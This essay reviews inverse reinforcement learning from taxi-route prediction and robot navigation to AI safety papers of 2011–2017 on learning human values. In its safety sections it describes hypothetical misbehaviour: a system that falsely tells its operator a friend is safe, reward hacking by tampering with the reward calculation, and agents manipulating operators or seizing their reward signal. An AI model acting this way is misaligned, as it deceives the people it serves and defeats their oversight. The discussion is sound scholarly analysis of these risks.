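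The companion paper added features for traffic reports, time of day and day of the week, and gave each road segment its own adjustable weight to account for anything the other features missed. With 80% of the trips used for training, the predicted routes shared 82.6% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72.5% for the fastest-route rule. Given the destination, the program also predicted the driver's choice at 55,725 intersections and was right 93.2% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the best of the older methods, which looked up what drivers had done there before.

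The same model can guess where a driver is going. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a destination is proportional to

The probability that a driver is heading to a particular destination, given the route so far, is proportional to (sum of exp(reward) over routes from here to the destination) / (sum of exp(reward) over routes from the start to the destination) × (probability of that destination before the trip).

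Suppose a cab is equally likely to be going east or west, with one sensible route each way, and each route has a reward of −4. After the cab drives a mile west, the rest of the western trip has a reward of −3 and the trip east has a reward of −5. This multiplies the western destination's term by e and divides the eastern one's by e, so the probability that the cab is going west rises to 88%.

In the companion paper's test on 1,881 trips, the program predicted a point on the map instead of choosing from a list. After 10% of the trip, its predictions were on average 6.7 kilometres from the true destination, compared with 7.7 kilometres for the best version of an existing method based only on the assumption that drivers take efficient paths. After 80% of the trip, both were off by about 4 kilometres.

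### Predicting a driver without knowing the reasons

All of these scores measure prediction. Ziebart and colleagues had hoped to recommend good routes, but they wrote that the quality of a recommendation is hard to assess. They tested predictions instead, without asking the drivers whether the learned costs were right.

The companion paper nevertheless says that its program models the reasons for actions and implicitly learns "the metric that the driver is actually trying to optimize". Two sentences later, it says more carefully that the model "does not explicitly understand that one route is more stressful than another", but does learn to imitate a driver who avoids stressful routes. If stressful roads tend to be narrow and full of left turns, a cost on lanes and turns predicts the avoidance without any measure of stress. The separate cost for each road segment can even account for a road's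 unpopularity without representing any reason for it.

It is also unclear whose reward the program learned. The researchers surveyed 21 students who drove regularly in the city and found that no more than 8 of them agreed on the best route between two familiar places. Fifteen changed their choice with the time of day or the weather. The program learned one set of weights for all 25 taxi drivers. Those weights describe the trade-off that best fits the group, which may not match any individual driver's. The taxi drivers also rated sporting events as a strong influence on their routes, nearly as strong as the time of day, but the list of features doesn't include sporting events.

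Ziebart and colleagues had a practical purpose, for which the weights only needed to predict behaviour. They said they wanted "a utility function useful for predicting driving behavior", which is a much easier target than the drivers' real one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues were less guarded later, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, where they described modelling human behaviour as "recovering a context-sensitive utility function" that explains what people did. A reader who knew only that sentence could easily think the program had found out what drivers value.

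### Parking lots and pedestrians

Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, returned to the method of matching feature totals with a robotic car. The researchers wrote the terms of the cost function, such as the path's smoothness and curvature, its distance from obstacles and its alignment with the main directions of the lot. The algorithm inferred how to trade these terms off from a few demonstrations in one parking lot, and the researchers then tested the result on the map of another. They demonstrated a tidy style, a sloppy one and one that used reverse gear freely. Like the simulated motorway experiment of 2004, this shows that one list of features can produce several ways of driving. It also involved a real but small change of setting, since the same considerations matter in both lots.

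By 2010 roboticists were citing such results as a group. In *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments*, Henry, Vollmer and colleagues (2010) wrote that IRL had been "applied successfully" to lane changes on a simulated highway, to the parking lot and to route planning. They then introduced their own method for steering a robot through crowds and tested it in a crowd simulator. The three earlier successes were rather different achievements. A simulated car copied its driver's style, as judged by eye, a real car could find its way around a parking lot, and a model forecast taxi routes.

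*Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, gives the most detail of the work with real pedestrians. They extended the maximum entropy model to several people at once, because each person's path depends on everyone else's. Five of their hand-chosen features concern the movement itself: travel time, acceleration, speed, closeness to other people and closeness to obstacles. Others concern decisions, such as whether to pass someone on the left or the right and whether to walk through the middle of a group.

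Some of the training data came from four people walking around a room of about 11 by 8 metres. They memorised newspaper articles posted at numbered places and all walked to the next place at a signal, so they often got in each other's way. An hour of this produced 81 recordings of the group's movements. Another 71 came from 12 minutes of video at a hotel entrance. On recordings held back from training, the model predicted the walkers' positions more accurately than three other methods.

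The researchers also showed each of ten people 40 animations of walkers' paths and asked whether a human or a program had produced each one. The viewers judged 79% of the real human paths to be human, compared with 68% of the new model's paths, 40% of those from the group's earlier method and 35% of those from a standard crowd model based on attracting and repelling forces. The test measured how human the paths looked, so a model could do well on it even if it misrepresented why people keep their distance.

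The model also ran on a robotic wheelchair, which moved around an obstacle and past an oncoming pedestrian in an office corridor. In one run the pedestrian insisted on passing on the side the robot had planned to use. The robot's forecast was wrong, but it kept updating the forecast as the situation changed. Kretzschmar and colleagues assumed that they knew where each pedestrian was going and that everyone was cooperating to let the others through. They noted that people would not cooperate this way in an evacuation. They also thought it might be undesirable for some robots to imitate pedestrians, and let an operator teach different behaviour by remote control.

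### Learning a cost without a list of features

In all of this work, people chose in advance which factors could matter, and the program learned only how much weight to give each one. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) removed much of the need to choose factors by hand. It replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that calculates a cost (a negative reward) from measurements such as the position and speed of a robot's gripper. The network can combine these measurements in ways nobody specified.

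They kept the maximum entropy assumption that the probability of a movement falls exponentially with its cost. For taxi routes, a program can calculate the total Z, because a map has a limited number of roads. A robot arm can move in endlessly many ways, and the physics of the objects that it touches may be unknown. Guided cost learning therefore estimates Z from a sample of the robot's own movements, in a loop:

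1. Run the current controller on the robot and record what happens.
2. Adjust the network so that the human demonstrations have low costs compared with the robot's movements, correcting for how likely the controller was to produce each movement.
3. Improve the controller a little under the new cost, and go back to step 1.

As the controller improves, its movements look more like the demonstrations, and the network has to find subtler differences between them.

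The researchers tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a robot with human-sized arms. In one task, the robot had to put a plate gently into a slot in a dish rack. With a hand-written cost, it moved too aggressively and cracked a plate. It succeeded in every trial with guided cost learning and in none with an earlier IRL method. In the other task, the robot had to pour almonds from one cup into another. It got 84.7% of the almonds into the target cup with guided cost learning, 10% with the earlier method, and none with a simpler cost formula that had no neural network.

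These results on real hardware are impressive, but the 84.7% belongs to a controller that the robot trained for the cup's new position while it was still learning the cost. Finn and colleagues also froze the learned cost and trained a new controller on it from scratch. This worked every time for the plate, at a slot between the demonstrated ones, but the score for the almonds fell to 34%. The researchers explained that, for complex movements, the learned costs tend to account for the demonstrations only locally. They wrote that one could still get a working robot by "retaining the learned policy, and discarding the cost function", but value learning needs a cost function that works in new situations.

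They came closest to testing recovery in a much simpler problem, a point moving towards a target. They had programmed the demonstrator, so they knew the true distribution of its paths, and the method's paths had nearly the same average and spread. The plate and almond tasks used human demonstrators, so they could measure only whether the robot did the task.

The method also needed more help than "no hand-designed features" might suggest. For each task, a person had to guide the robot's arm through 20 to 30 demonstrations. In the dish task, the network received the gripper's position relative to the correct slot, so the researchers had already given it the goal's location. In the pouring task, it had to locate the cup from camera images, which a separate program had first reduced to a few visual points. The researchers also set the penalty on motor force by hand and added rules that the cost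 should change smoothly over time and keep falling along a demonstration. The second rule builds in the assumption that the person is making steady progress towards an end state, which is true of putting away a plate. When Finn and colleagues tried to learn a cost directly from the camera's pixels, they found the problem "too underdetermined to succeed".

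## Safety writings on learned values, 2011 to 2015

The best-known safety writings on learned values from 2011 to 2015 made little use of the Stanford helicopter's airshow or the 2008 study of Pittsburgh's taxi drivers, although both were available by the end of 2010 as evidence that machines could learn human values. Their arguments drew on the mathematics of ideal agents, psychology and the way people get to know one another. The writings that discussed IRL cited the papers that had defined it.

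### Agents that are unsure of their goal

LessWrong's *Value learning* traces the idea to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey objected that a very capable reinforcement learning agent would pursue its own reward rather than what people want. He instead proposed an agent that does not know its goal at the start. It assigns a probability to each of many possible utility functions, which resemble reward functions but score whole histories of events.

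*Value learners and wireheading* explains how such an agent chooses. It looks at every history that could follow an action and asks which utility functions would then seem likely. In symbols, the score of an action a is

Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h),

where h is a possible history and U a possible utility function. Suppose a household robot thinks it equally likely that its owner wants tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 10, the wrong one nothing, and asking costs 1. If the robot makes tea at once, it expects 5. If it asks first and the answer settles the matter, it expects 9, so it asks.

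The difficult part is P(U | h), the rule that turns events into evidence about values. If the owner says "tea" only to be polite, a robot that takes the answer at face value makes the wrong drink. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, quote Dewey's condition for success, which is that people must give the agent "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". IRL provides one such idea by treating behaviour as the evidence. A robot result could have shown how well this works in practice, but Dewey was arguing about the design of an ideal agent. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, grouped Dewey's paper with two others that used "the mathematics of rational agents". Dewey also claimed only that the conditions for building a safe value learner are "in some ways less demanding" than those for other designs,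 according to an early abstract that Tyler (2011) posted to an online discussion group.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, discussed value learning in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 21*, a reading group's summary, presents it as one way a machine could acquire human values without anyone writing them down. The machine would still need a criterion for what counts as valuable. Candidates include whatever a particular simulated person would report as their values and whatever some other AI elsewhere in the universe values. Both are thought experiments that no one had tried on a machine.

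In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) credits Dewey and a 2012 paper by Goertzel and Pitt with the suggestion that agents should learn values, and compares this to the way children learn values. Armstrong's own subject was the danger that an agent still learning its values may try to influence which values it ends up with.

### Choices as evidence of what people want

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) drew more on experiments, though mostly to show how difficult the problem is. In one, men saw photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes swapped the photographs by sleight of hand, then asked the men to explain their choice. Very few noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. People who know their own preferences this poorly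 cannot simply describe them to a programmer.

Muehlhauser and Helm also thought it unsafe to have a machine learn ethics from examples. They retold a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well, even on pictures held back from its training, but failed on a new set taken in the same forest. Someone then noticed that the original pictures with tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A later safety paper from the same institute reverses the weather and calls the story a parable, so the story is better treated as an illustration than as an experimental result.

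Muehlhauser and Helm were more hopeful about two established fields. Choice modelling estimates people's preferences statistically from the options they pick, and preference acquisition (also called preference elicitation) covers methods for getting someone's preferences into a program. They suggested extending both fields to extract preferences from behaviour and brain activity. They cited a 2004 algorithm by Nielsen and Jensen that learns a person's utility function from inconsistent choices by treating the inconsistencies as random departures from a "true" function.

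They doubted that the departures are random. Neuroscientists had found evidence that the brain has at least two systems for assigning value, one that plans towards goals and one that repeats whatever worked before. Mary, a character in their chapter, wants cake but wishes she did not. If she eats it on seven evenings out of ten, a method that treats the other three as random slips will infer that she prefers cake, but one that separates habit from planning might show that she refuses it whenever she stops to think.

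Muehlhauser and Helm said that researchers "may be able" to read a consistent utility function from the planning system, but that this would be only a preliminary step. Even that step depends on people endorsing the planning system's judgements over those of habit, and a record of their choices does not show which they would endorse. The discussion concerns economics and neuroscience and does not mention IRL or robots.

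### Hibbard's case for optimism

In April 2012 Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), began exchanging letters with Hibbard for publication. Muehlhauser and a colleague had written elsewhere that specifying what humans value "may be extraordinarily difficult". Hibbard called this "overly pessimistic about machines learning human values" and offered three kinds of evidence.

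The first argument was that people are good at learning what others value if they spend a long time close to them, so machines much more intelligent than people should be able to do it too. But people have similar bodies and brains, so they can use their own reactions as a guide to someone else's, an advantage that has little to do with intelligence.

Hibbard also appealed to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns an accurate model of its world. Human values are part of the world, so AIXI's model must include them. This shows that such an agent could predict what people do, but accurate prediction does not necessarily show which reward is the right one.

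Only the third argument used a working technology. Linguists had spent generations writing down the rules of language, but programs that followed those rules worked poorly. Programs that learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text did better, though Hibbard noted that they were still inaccurate. Perhaps a machine can likewise learn from examples the values that nobody can state as rules. This is the best of the three arguments, and it resembles the argument from robots because in both cases a method succeeded where hand-written rules had failed. But any speaker of a language can judge whether a sentence is right, and there is no comparable check on a machine's account of someone's values, because people are often wrong about what they value.

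Muehlhauser granted that a sufficiently intelligent machine could learn human values, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". The problem was to build a machine that would act on what it had learned. Muehlhauser compared succeeding at the first attempt to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. There was also a philosophical obstacle, because nobody had settled what "human values" means, whether the term covers people's present wishes or those they would have after reflection, or how to combine the wishes of different people.

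Hibbard answered that, over a broad range of solutions to these problems, the machine's goal would give human extinction a "maximally negative" value. When questioned, Hibbard softened this to "nearly maximal" and withdrew the word "broad". Hibbard attributed the disagreement to different intuitions and said, "I do not have a proof of a solution". The remark about pessimism is therefore an opinion supported by analogies, none of which involves a robot.

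### Russell on what a goal leaves out

In November 2014, Russell wrote an invited comment for the online magazine Edge on *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk that dismissed fears of a machine takeover as a kind of religion. In the comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), he warned that if a goal mentions only some of the things a system can affect, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

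For example, suppose a program has 10 units of power to divide between heating and ventilating a building. If its goal includes only warmth, it spends all 10 on heating and leaves the people inside without fresh air. This is a good reason not to rely on hand-written goals, but IRL has the same weakness if its designers include no feature for air quality.

In a later answer to Edge's annual question for 2015, Russell named IRL as "one possibility" for aligning machines with human values. His example was an imaginary robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, while a robot with an English owner learns that tea is desirable in all circumstances. The robot learns to help someone who wants tea, without coming to want tea itself.

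Russell did not think the problem easy, since people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", but gave five reasons for optimism:

- There is a great deal of data about what people do and how others judge it.
- Machines can share what they learn about values that people have in common.
- Makers of household robots and self-driving cars have a financial reason to solve the problem.
- Learning values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.
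- A cautious machine that is very unsure of people's values could talk with them at length before doing anything serious.

The fourth reason is the most doubtful. A careful enough experiment can usually expose a wrong theory about the physical world, but a wrong theory about someone's values may fit everything the person ever does. The fifth reason partly answers this problem, because conversation gives the machine evidence that watching does not. Russell did not support any of the five with an example of a robot that had learned a reward. He gave household robots and cars as a reason to work on value alignment, not as evidence that it would succeed.

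### The friend in hiding

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) discusses the limits of IRL more fully than any other paper from this period. Soares first considers training a machine on outcomes that people have labelled as good or bad. These examples would leave gaps. If every happy person in them is a real human, the machine may learn to value anything human-shaped that looks happy, and build mechanical dolls. It should ask people about such gaps, but it may fail to identify which ones matter. In Soares's example, the machine spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and its programmers have lost interest by the time it asks whether brains are necessary.

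Soares uses the term "do what I mean" architecture for a system that uses a good model of people to act as its operators intend. Such a system could work out on its own that people care more about brains than breezes. Soares writes that IRL "can be viewed as" an architecture of this kind, because the program tries to identify and maximise another agent's reward. He cites only Ng and Russell's 2000 paper for this, and immediately adds that existing versions of IRL "do not capture the full problem".

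The objection is that people care about things they never observe. Soares gives the example of an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use the resources it saves to improve the operator's life. In both cases it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it. Suppose the friend's safety is worth 10 to the operator and the improvements are worth 2.

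| | Friend taken to safety | Friend abandoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the operator hears | The friend is safe | The friend is safe |
| Improvements to the operator's life | None | Some |
| Value judged by what the operator observes | 10 | 12 |
| Value judged by what really happened | 10 | 2 |

A system that scores outcomes by what the operator observes abandons the friend. Most people would be appalled if they knew. The deception can also corrupt what a program learns from watching the operator. An operator who believes the false report carries on contentedly, so a program that wrongly assumes the operator knows the truth will conclude that the operator does not care that the friend is in danger.

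The robotics experiments avoided most of this problem. The pilot could see the helicopter, and taxi drivers usually knew the roads they were choosing between. In tasks like these, people respond to roughly the same facts that the program has. That is no longer true once the machine is more capable than the person and controls what the person hears.

Soares raised two further difficulties. A system that models how its operator's wishes affect its own goals might manipulate the operator into wanting something easier to provide. Its method for extracting wishes must also keep working as its model of the operator changes from a simple reward function to a body made of cells and atoms. Soares concluded that more research on IRL "may also be a good start", but did not claim that the method already worked.

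Soares cited one experiment with real hardware, as a warning. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used tracks on its board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby machines, relying on features of the world that nobody had thought to include.

### One recommendation in two wordings

The most prominent endorsement of IRL in these years appeared in a document accompanying an open letter that gathered more than 8,000 signatures. In it, Russell and colleagues argued for research on machines that learn values. They reasoned that nobody could write a utility function that captures even a single body of law, because legislators rely on people to apply the law flexibly, and that an ordinary reinforcement learner, once capable enough, might seize control of its own reward signal. They named IRL as an example of an approach that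 "may offer" a way forward, citing Russell's 1998 paper and his 2000 paper with Ng.

The published article describes IRL as inferring the preferences of "another rational or nearly rational actor". In their draft of 23 January 2015, Russell and colleagues had instead described an actor "assumed to be a reinforcement learner itself". *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer document from the Future of Life Institute, has the draft's wording and the same two references. The institute funded research, and Tegmark was its president.

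The two descriptions can lead to different conclusions. Someone who has just moved to a city may try several roads to find the fastest. An observer who assumes the driver is nearly rational could take the slow trips as a sign that the driver likes those roads, while one who assumes the driver is still learning would give the early trips less weight. The published wording fits the cited theory better, since Ng and Russell's inequalities describe an agent that already has the best policy. But the draft may have meant only an agent that tries to maximise a reward, so the change may have been just a clarification. Either way, the sentence makes an assumption about people without citing any study of people to support it.

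Russell and colleagues made no claim about IRL stronger than "may," and they listed alternatives to it in the same passage. Researchers could make different assumptions about how people think, or copy the way people acquire ethical values.

### Theory without robots

None of these discussions of learned values uses a robot's success as evidence that human values can be learned. When the writers cite work in support of IRL, they cite theory. The 2015 article and the longer survey come closest to an exception, because their openings list self-driving vehicles and walking robots among AI's successes. But they use these examples to show that AI was advancing quickly, and do not connect them to the later passages on IRL.

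The robot results were available, so the writers' aims are a likelier explanation. Most of them wanted to persuade readers that value learning was an unsolved problem, and successful helicopter flights would not have supported that claim. Some also distrusted this kind of evidence. The survey says that learning ethics looks easier "over limited domains", which is roughly what the robot experiments suggest. But it adds that a superintelligent machine would have options that no weaker test system has, so its ethics would have to generalise in a way nobody could test beforehand. It reports an argument that experiments are therefore not enough, and that researchers also need deductive arguments for a method's safety. Soares made the similar point that designers who forget an important value when training a system will probably forget it when testing too.

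These are strong reasons not to infer too much from a robot. But the two theory papers are not sufficient evidence either, because their deductive arguments are only as good as their assumptions. Neither paper tested IRL on real people, whereas the taxi study did.

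## Safety writings that cited the robots, 2016 and 2017

A 2016 research agenda on AI safety cited the Stanford helicopter and a robot that had learned to put plates in a rack. Other safety papers of 2016 and 2017 cited the robotics work for narrower purposes. Russell, the best-known advocate of learning values from behaviour, appealed to mathematical proofs instead.

A reading group on Bostrom's book had already briefly linked robotics to value learning. *Superintelligence 21* lists a quadcopter that uses IRL "to infer what its teacher wants it to do". That wording describes the machine as working out a person's wishes, but the example is cited only as related work.

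### How safety and robotics came together

By 2016 some of the same people were working in both robotics and AI safety. Abbeel, who had worked on the helicopter and on guided cost learning, joined Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell on a safety paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It proposed that a robot should learn a person's values by working with that person.

Machine learning researchers had also begun to write about safety for one another. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought that public discussion had focused too much on extreme scenarios, and set out five problems that researchers could start testing on existing systems. They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The people they thanked for comments included Chelsea Finn, who led the work on guided cost learning, and Jessica Taylor, who led the MIRI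 agenda that cites the helicopter research.

Funding from the Future of Life Institute also helped, supporting the work on cooperative IRL and part of the work on *Concrete Problems*. In 2016, the institute published a review of the safety papers at NIPS, a large machine learning conference, with a separate heading for IRL. People writing about safety were now more likely to know the robotics papers, and their readers probably expected references to working systems, though the robots were no better as evidence about human values than before.

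### The helicopter as evidence for imitation

The clearest citation is in MIRI's *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), which surveys eight research topics. The paper argues that machines should learn what people want because human values are too complex and too dependent on context to write down, but it does not use robots to support this argument. It mentions the helicopter under another topic, "robust human imitation".

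Taylor and colleagues thought it close to impossible to write a correct goal by hand, and similarly hard to specify a correct way to learn one. A machine might learn goals that resemble ours and differ only in cases nobody has encountered yet. So they considered having the machine do what a trusted person would do after some time to think. If the machine gets this right, the result should be no worse than if that person had the machine's abilities. Even this target must be defined carefully, because a machine rewarded for predicting the person accurately might operate on the person's brain to learn more.

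They then reviewed methods for imitating people. They described IRL as imitating a demonstrator by learning the reward function that the demonstrator is more or less maximising. They wrote that it had been "successfully applied to autonomous helicopter control, achieving human-level performance", citing the 2010 paper by Abbeel, Coates and Ng, and that guided cost learning was "producing good results in robotic control tasks with complicated objectives". In the next sentence, they warned that IRL "may not scale safely" because it wrongly assumes that demonstrators are maximising a reward function, when people are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral".

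The flights support this argument better than they would one about learning values. Imitation only requires the machine to match a person's performance, and the helicopter did that. The description "human-level" is fair, and even modest, because the pilot considered the flights better than the demonstrations. It is less clear that IRL was responsible, since the flights depended mainly on a learned path and the engineers chose the reward weights by hand.

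The difference between the tasks matters more. Taylor and colleagues wanted a machine to do what someone would do after thinking it over, but a pilot in the middle of a flip has no time to deliberate, so the flights don't show how to imitate decisions made that way.

Taylor and colleagues conceded much of this. As far as they knew, nobody had asked which tasks a machine could imitate with some guarantee. They also found it unclear whether imitation would extend to an engineer designing a new type of jet engine or a topologist answering questions about mathematics. To imitate such people, a machine might need a detailed psychological model of them, which could be much harder to build than a machine that does the engineering directly.

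They also had an unusually strict standard in mind, such as a guarantee that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. Test flights can't provide such a guarantee. The Stanford helicopter made 25 emergency landings without damage, but a machine that failed one landing in ten would still have about a 7% chance of doing the same.

Taylor and colleagues accepted that IRL had worked on robots, but did not conclude that it would work for human values. No other formal paper comes closer to making the proof-of-concept argument.

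### Demonstrations as a way to avoid accidents

Amodei and colleagues cited the robotics work for a narrower point. A machine that learns by trial and error has to explore by trying actions whose results it can't yet predict. The worst result in a video game is a lost life, but in the real world, they wrote, "Robot helicopters may run into the ground or damage property". An engineer can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground, but that works only when the engineer knows in advance what can go wrong.

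One suggestion in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) was to start from demonstrations, using IRL or apprenticeship learning. The paper cited a 2005 paper by Abbeel and Ng and work on imitation by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. It added that recent progress with neural networks, a reference to guided cost learning, suggested that it "might also be possible to reduce the need for exploration" in more advanced systems. A small set of demonstrations could give the machine a safe starting policy, and the machine would then explore only near that policy.

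The 2005 paper is suitable evidence for this, but it has little to do with learning values. In it, according to *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), Abbeel and Ng assumed that the learner could observe the true costs but did not know how the world responds to actions. According to the same source, their guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε³ expert recordings and 1/ε⁵ interactions with the world, where ε is the acceptable error. Halving the error would therefore take about eight times as many recordings and 32 times as many interactions. These are worst-case figures, but the guarantee is weak for a small set of demonstrations.

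A test on a simulated helicopter also suggests that demonstrations at the start may not be enough. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) compares several ways of learning to hover and to fly a nose-in funnel. One of Abbeel's algorithms, which used expert demonstrations only in the first round, improved at first and then levelled off. The paper attributes this to the lack of demonstrations in later rounds.

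Guided cost learning is weaker support because its robot explored throughout training. The Stanford helicopter would have been a better example, since the team recorded a human pilot to learn how the helicopter responded to the controls, but Amodei and colleagues mention robot helicopters only as machines that might crash.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cited guided cost learning a second time, together with Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, in its discussion of reward hacking, in which a machine gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend, for example by tampering with whatever calculates the reward. One possible defence is to learn the reward function in advance, perhaps by IRL, and then fix it so that the machine cannot influence it. But the paper noted that the machine then can't improve the reward function later. This can be a serious drawback, as the almond-pouring robot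 did much worse with a frozen cost.

Both agendas also cited a 2014 paper by Daniel and colleagues in which robots learned a reward from human feedback on their behaviour. Taylor and colleagues noted that this approach, which did not depend on IRL, had improved on hand-coded rewards.

### A robot that expects to be taught

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called IRL "certainly relevant to the value alignment problem". They cited Russell's 1998 paper, Ng and Russell's algorithms and Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method, but no helicopter flight. They also argued that IRL alone is not a solution, for two reasons. First, as in Russell's coffee example, the robot might come to want coffee itself, when it should only learn to fetch it. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because the robot never learns where the spare coffee is or what to do if someone leaves the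 pot on the heat.

Cooperative IRL treats learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. The robot's later actions also affect the shared reward, so the person has a reason to teach the robot, and it has a reason to learn.

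In their example, a person makes two office supplies and the robot then makes many more. The person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each.

| The person makes | Worth to the person | The robot then makes | Worth to the person | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

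Making two staples is the better choice for someone working alone, but it leads the robot to infer wrongly that the person may strongly prefer staples. By giving up 0.02 in reward, the person gains 4.1 from the robot's work. A person who knows that a robot is learning should therefore sometimes act differently from an expert working alone, although most IRL methods assume expert behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated grid, with 500 randomly chosen rewards and either three or ten features. The robot inferred the reward with Ziebart's maximum entropy method. One simulated teacher went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while the other also visited other good places to show the robot where they were. The robot did better with the second teacher on all three measures, including how close the learned reward came to the true one. The experiment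 could test directly whether the robot recovered the teacher's reward because the teacher was a program whose reward was known.

The theory was also far from a working robot. Its authors acknowledged that calculating the best pair of policies assumes that one can program both the person and the robot. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the related criticism that an efficient solution to the game might have the person send the robot the reward's parameters in code. Few people could express their values that way.

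The calculation was also slow. The number of options to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible rewards until Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues introduced a faster method in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In 2016, Amodei and colleagues mentioned cooperative IRL as a way to avoid harmful side effects, but wrote that researchers were still "a long way away from practical systems".

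### Success without knowing the reward

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh wrote that rules of thumb for choosing among possible rewards had led to "successful applications of IRL to the problem of learning from demonstration", and gave the 2006 helicopter aerobatics paper as their example. In the same sentence, they warned that failing to identify the reward raises "fundamental challenges" about how well and how safely an agent will act in other tasks. Their reference list includes two helicopter papers alongside works by Bostrom, Russell and colleagues, and Amodei and colleagues.

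Here the helicopter flights are cited as evidence that a program can perform a task without knowing the demonstrator's reward, and so as a reason to worry about the next task. This is more careful than concluding that values can be learned because IRL worked.

Their proposed remedy is to watch the same person do many tasks. In each task, the person's reward is the sum of a known part, such as points for parking a car, and an unknown part that the program has to find. The unknown part, such as not wanting to box in the neighbours, stays the same across tasks.

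If the program can choose the tasks, it can estimate a situation's value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose the value is between −1 and 1, and the person can either stay in the situation or leave for one worth 0. The person leaves, so the value is at most 0. The program then adds a bonus of 0.5 for staying, and the person stays, so the value is at least −0.5. Each task halves the range, so after ten tasks it is about 0.002 wide. A single task can test every situation at once, so a larger world doesn't require more tasks.

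Ordinary life does not let a program set the bonuses. For that case, Amin, Jiang and Singh had the person correct the program whenever it did noticeably worse than the person would have done. The program keeps a set of candidate rewards and acts on the one at the centre, so each correction rules out a large part of the set. With d features and a tolerance of ε, the number of corrections is at most

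2d(d + 1) × log(4√d/ε).

With 24 features, as in the 2006 helicopter reward, and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 6,300 corrections in the worst case. The paper also proves that the worst-case number of corrections grows at least in proportion to the number of features, whatever method is used. The theorems assume a person who always knows the best action and notices every serious mistake, and no experiment in the paper tests how people would behave.

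### Values from emotions and stories

Other writers on value learning in 2016 looked for evidence outside robotics. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) mentioned IRL as one suggested approach and cited Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, but cited no work with robots. Sotala complained that nobody proposing value learning had satisfactorily defined human values.

Sotala argued that a record of people's preferences is not enough, because it leaves out the reasons for them. American landowners once had rights over the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. A program given only the landowners' preference for owning the air could not tell that flights high overhead did them little harm, because that depends on why they wanted the rights. A successful helicopter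 flight does not answer this objection, since a pilot's reward function would not contain the pilot's reasons either.

Sotala did use a successful AI system, DeepMind's Atari-playing program, as evidence. In *Space Invaders*, the program had learned to represent situations of similar value similarly, even when they looked different on the screen. Sotala took this as support for the view that people group situations into concepts by how rewarding they are, and suggested that human values are concepts that have picked up positive or negative feelings in this way. This is evidence about how a mind might store values, not about whether a machine can infer them by watching people.

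*Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* starts from the hypothesis that a machine could learn a culture's unspoken values by reading its stories, and describes preliminary work. *Learning from Stories*, a related paper by Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, introduces Quixote, a system that builds a reward function from example stories, and tests it in a simulated grid called Pharmacy World.

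### Russell's appeal to proof

The most confident statement about IRL from these years is on a slide from Russell's 2016 talk *AI: The Story So Far*. The talk describes the method and then has the line "Algorithms and theorems already in place: probably approximately aligned learning". The last phrase adapts "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how much data a program needs to be very likely to be nearly right.

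Abbeel and Ng's 2004 theorem has this form, but it guarantees only performance close to the expert's and does not determine the expert's reward. If Russell meant this sort of theorem, the word "aligned" overstates the result. The slide also makes a stronger claim than his article with Dewey and Tegmark the year before, where they wrote only that IRL "may offer" a way forward. Later in the talk, Russell listed the obstacles, including that people are "nasty, irrational, inconsistent".

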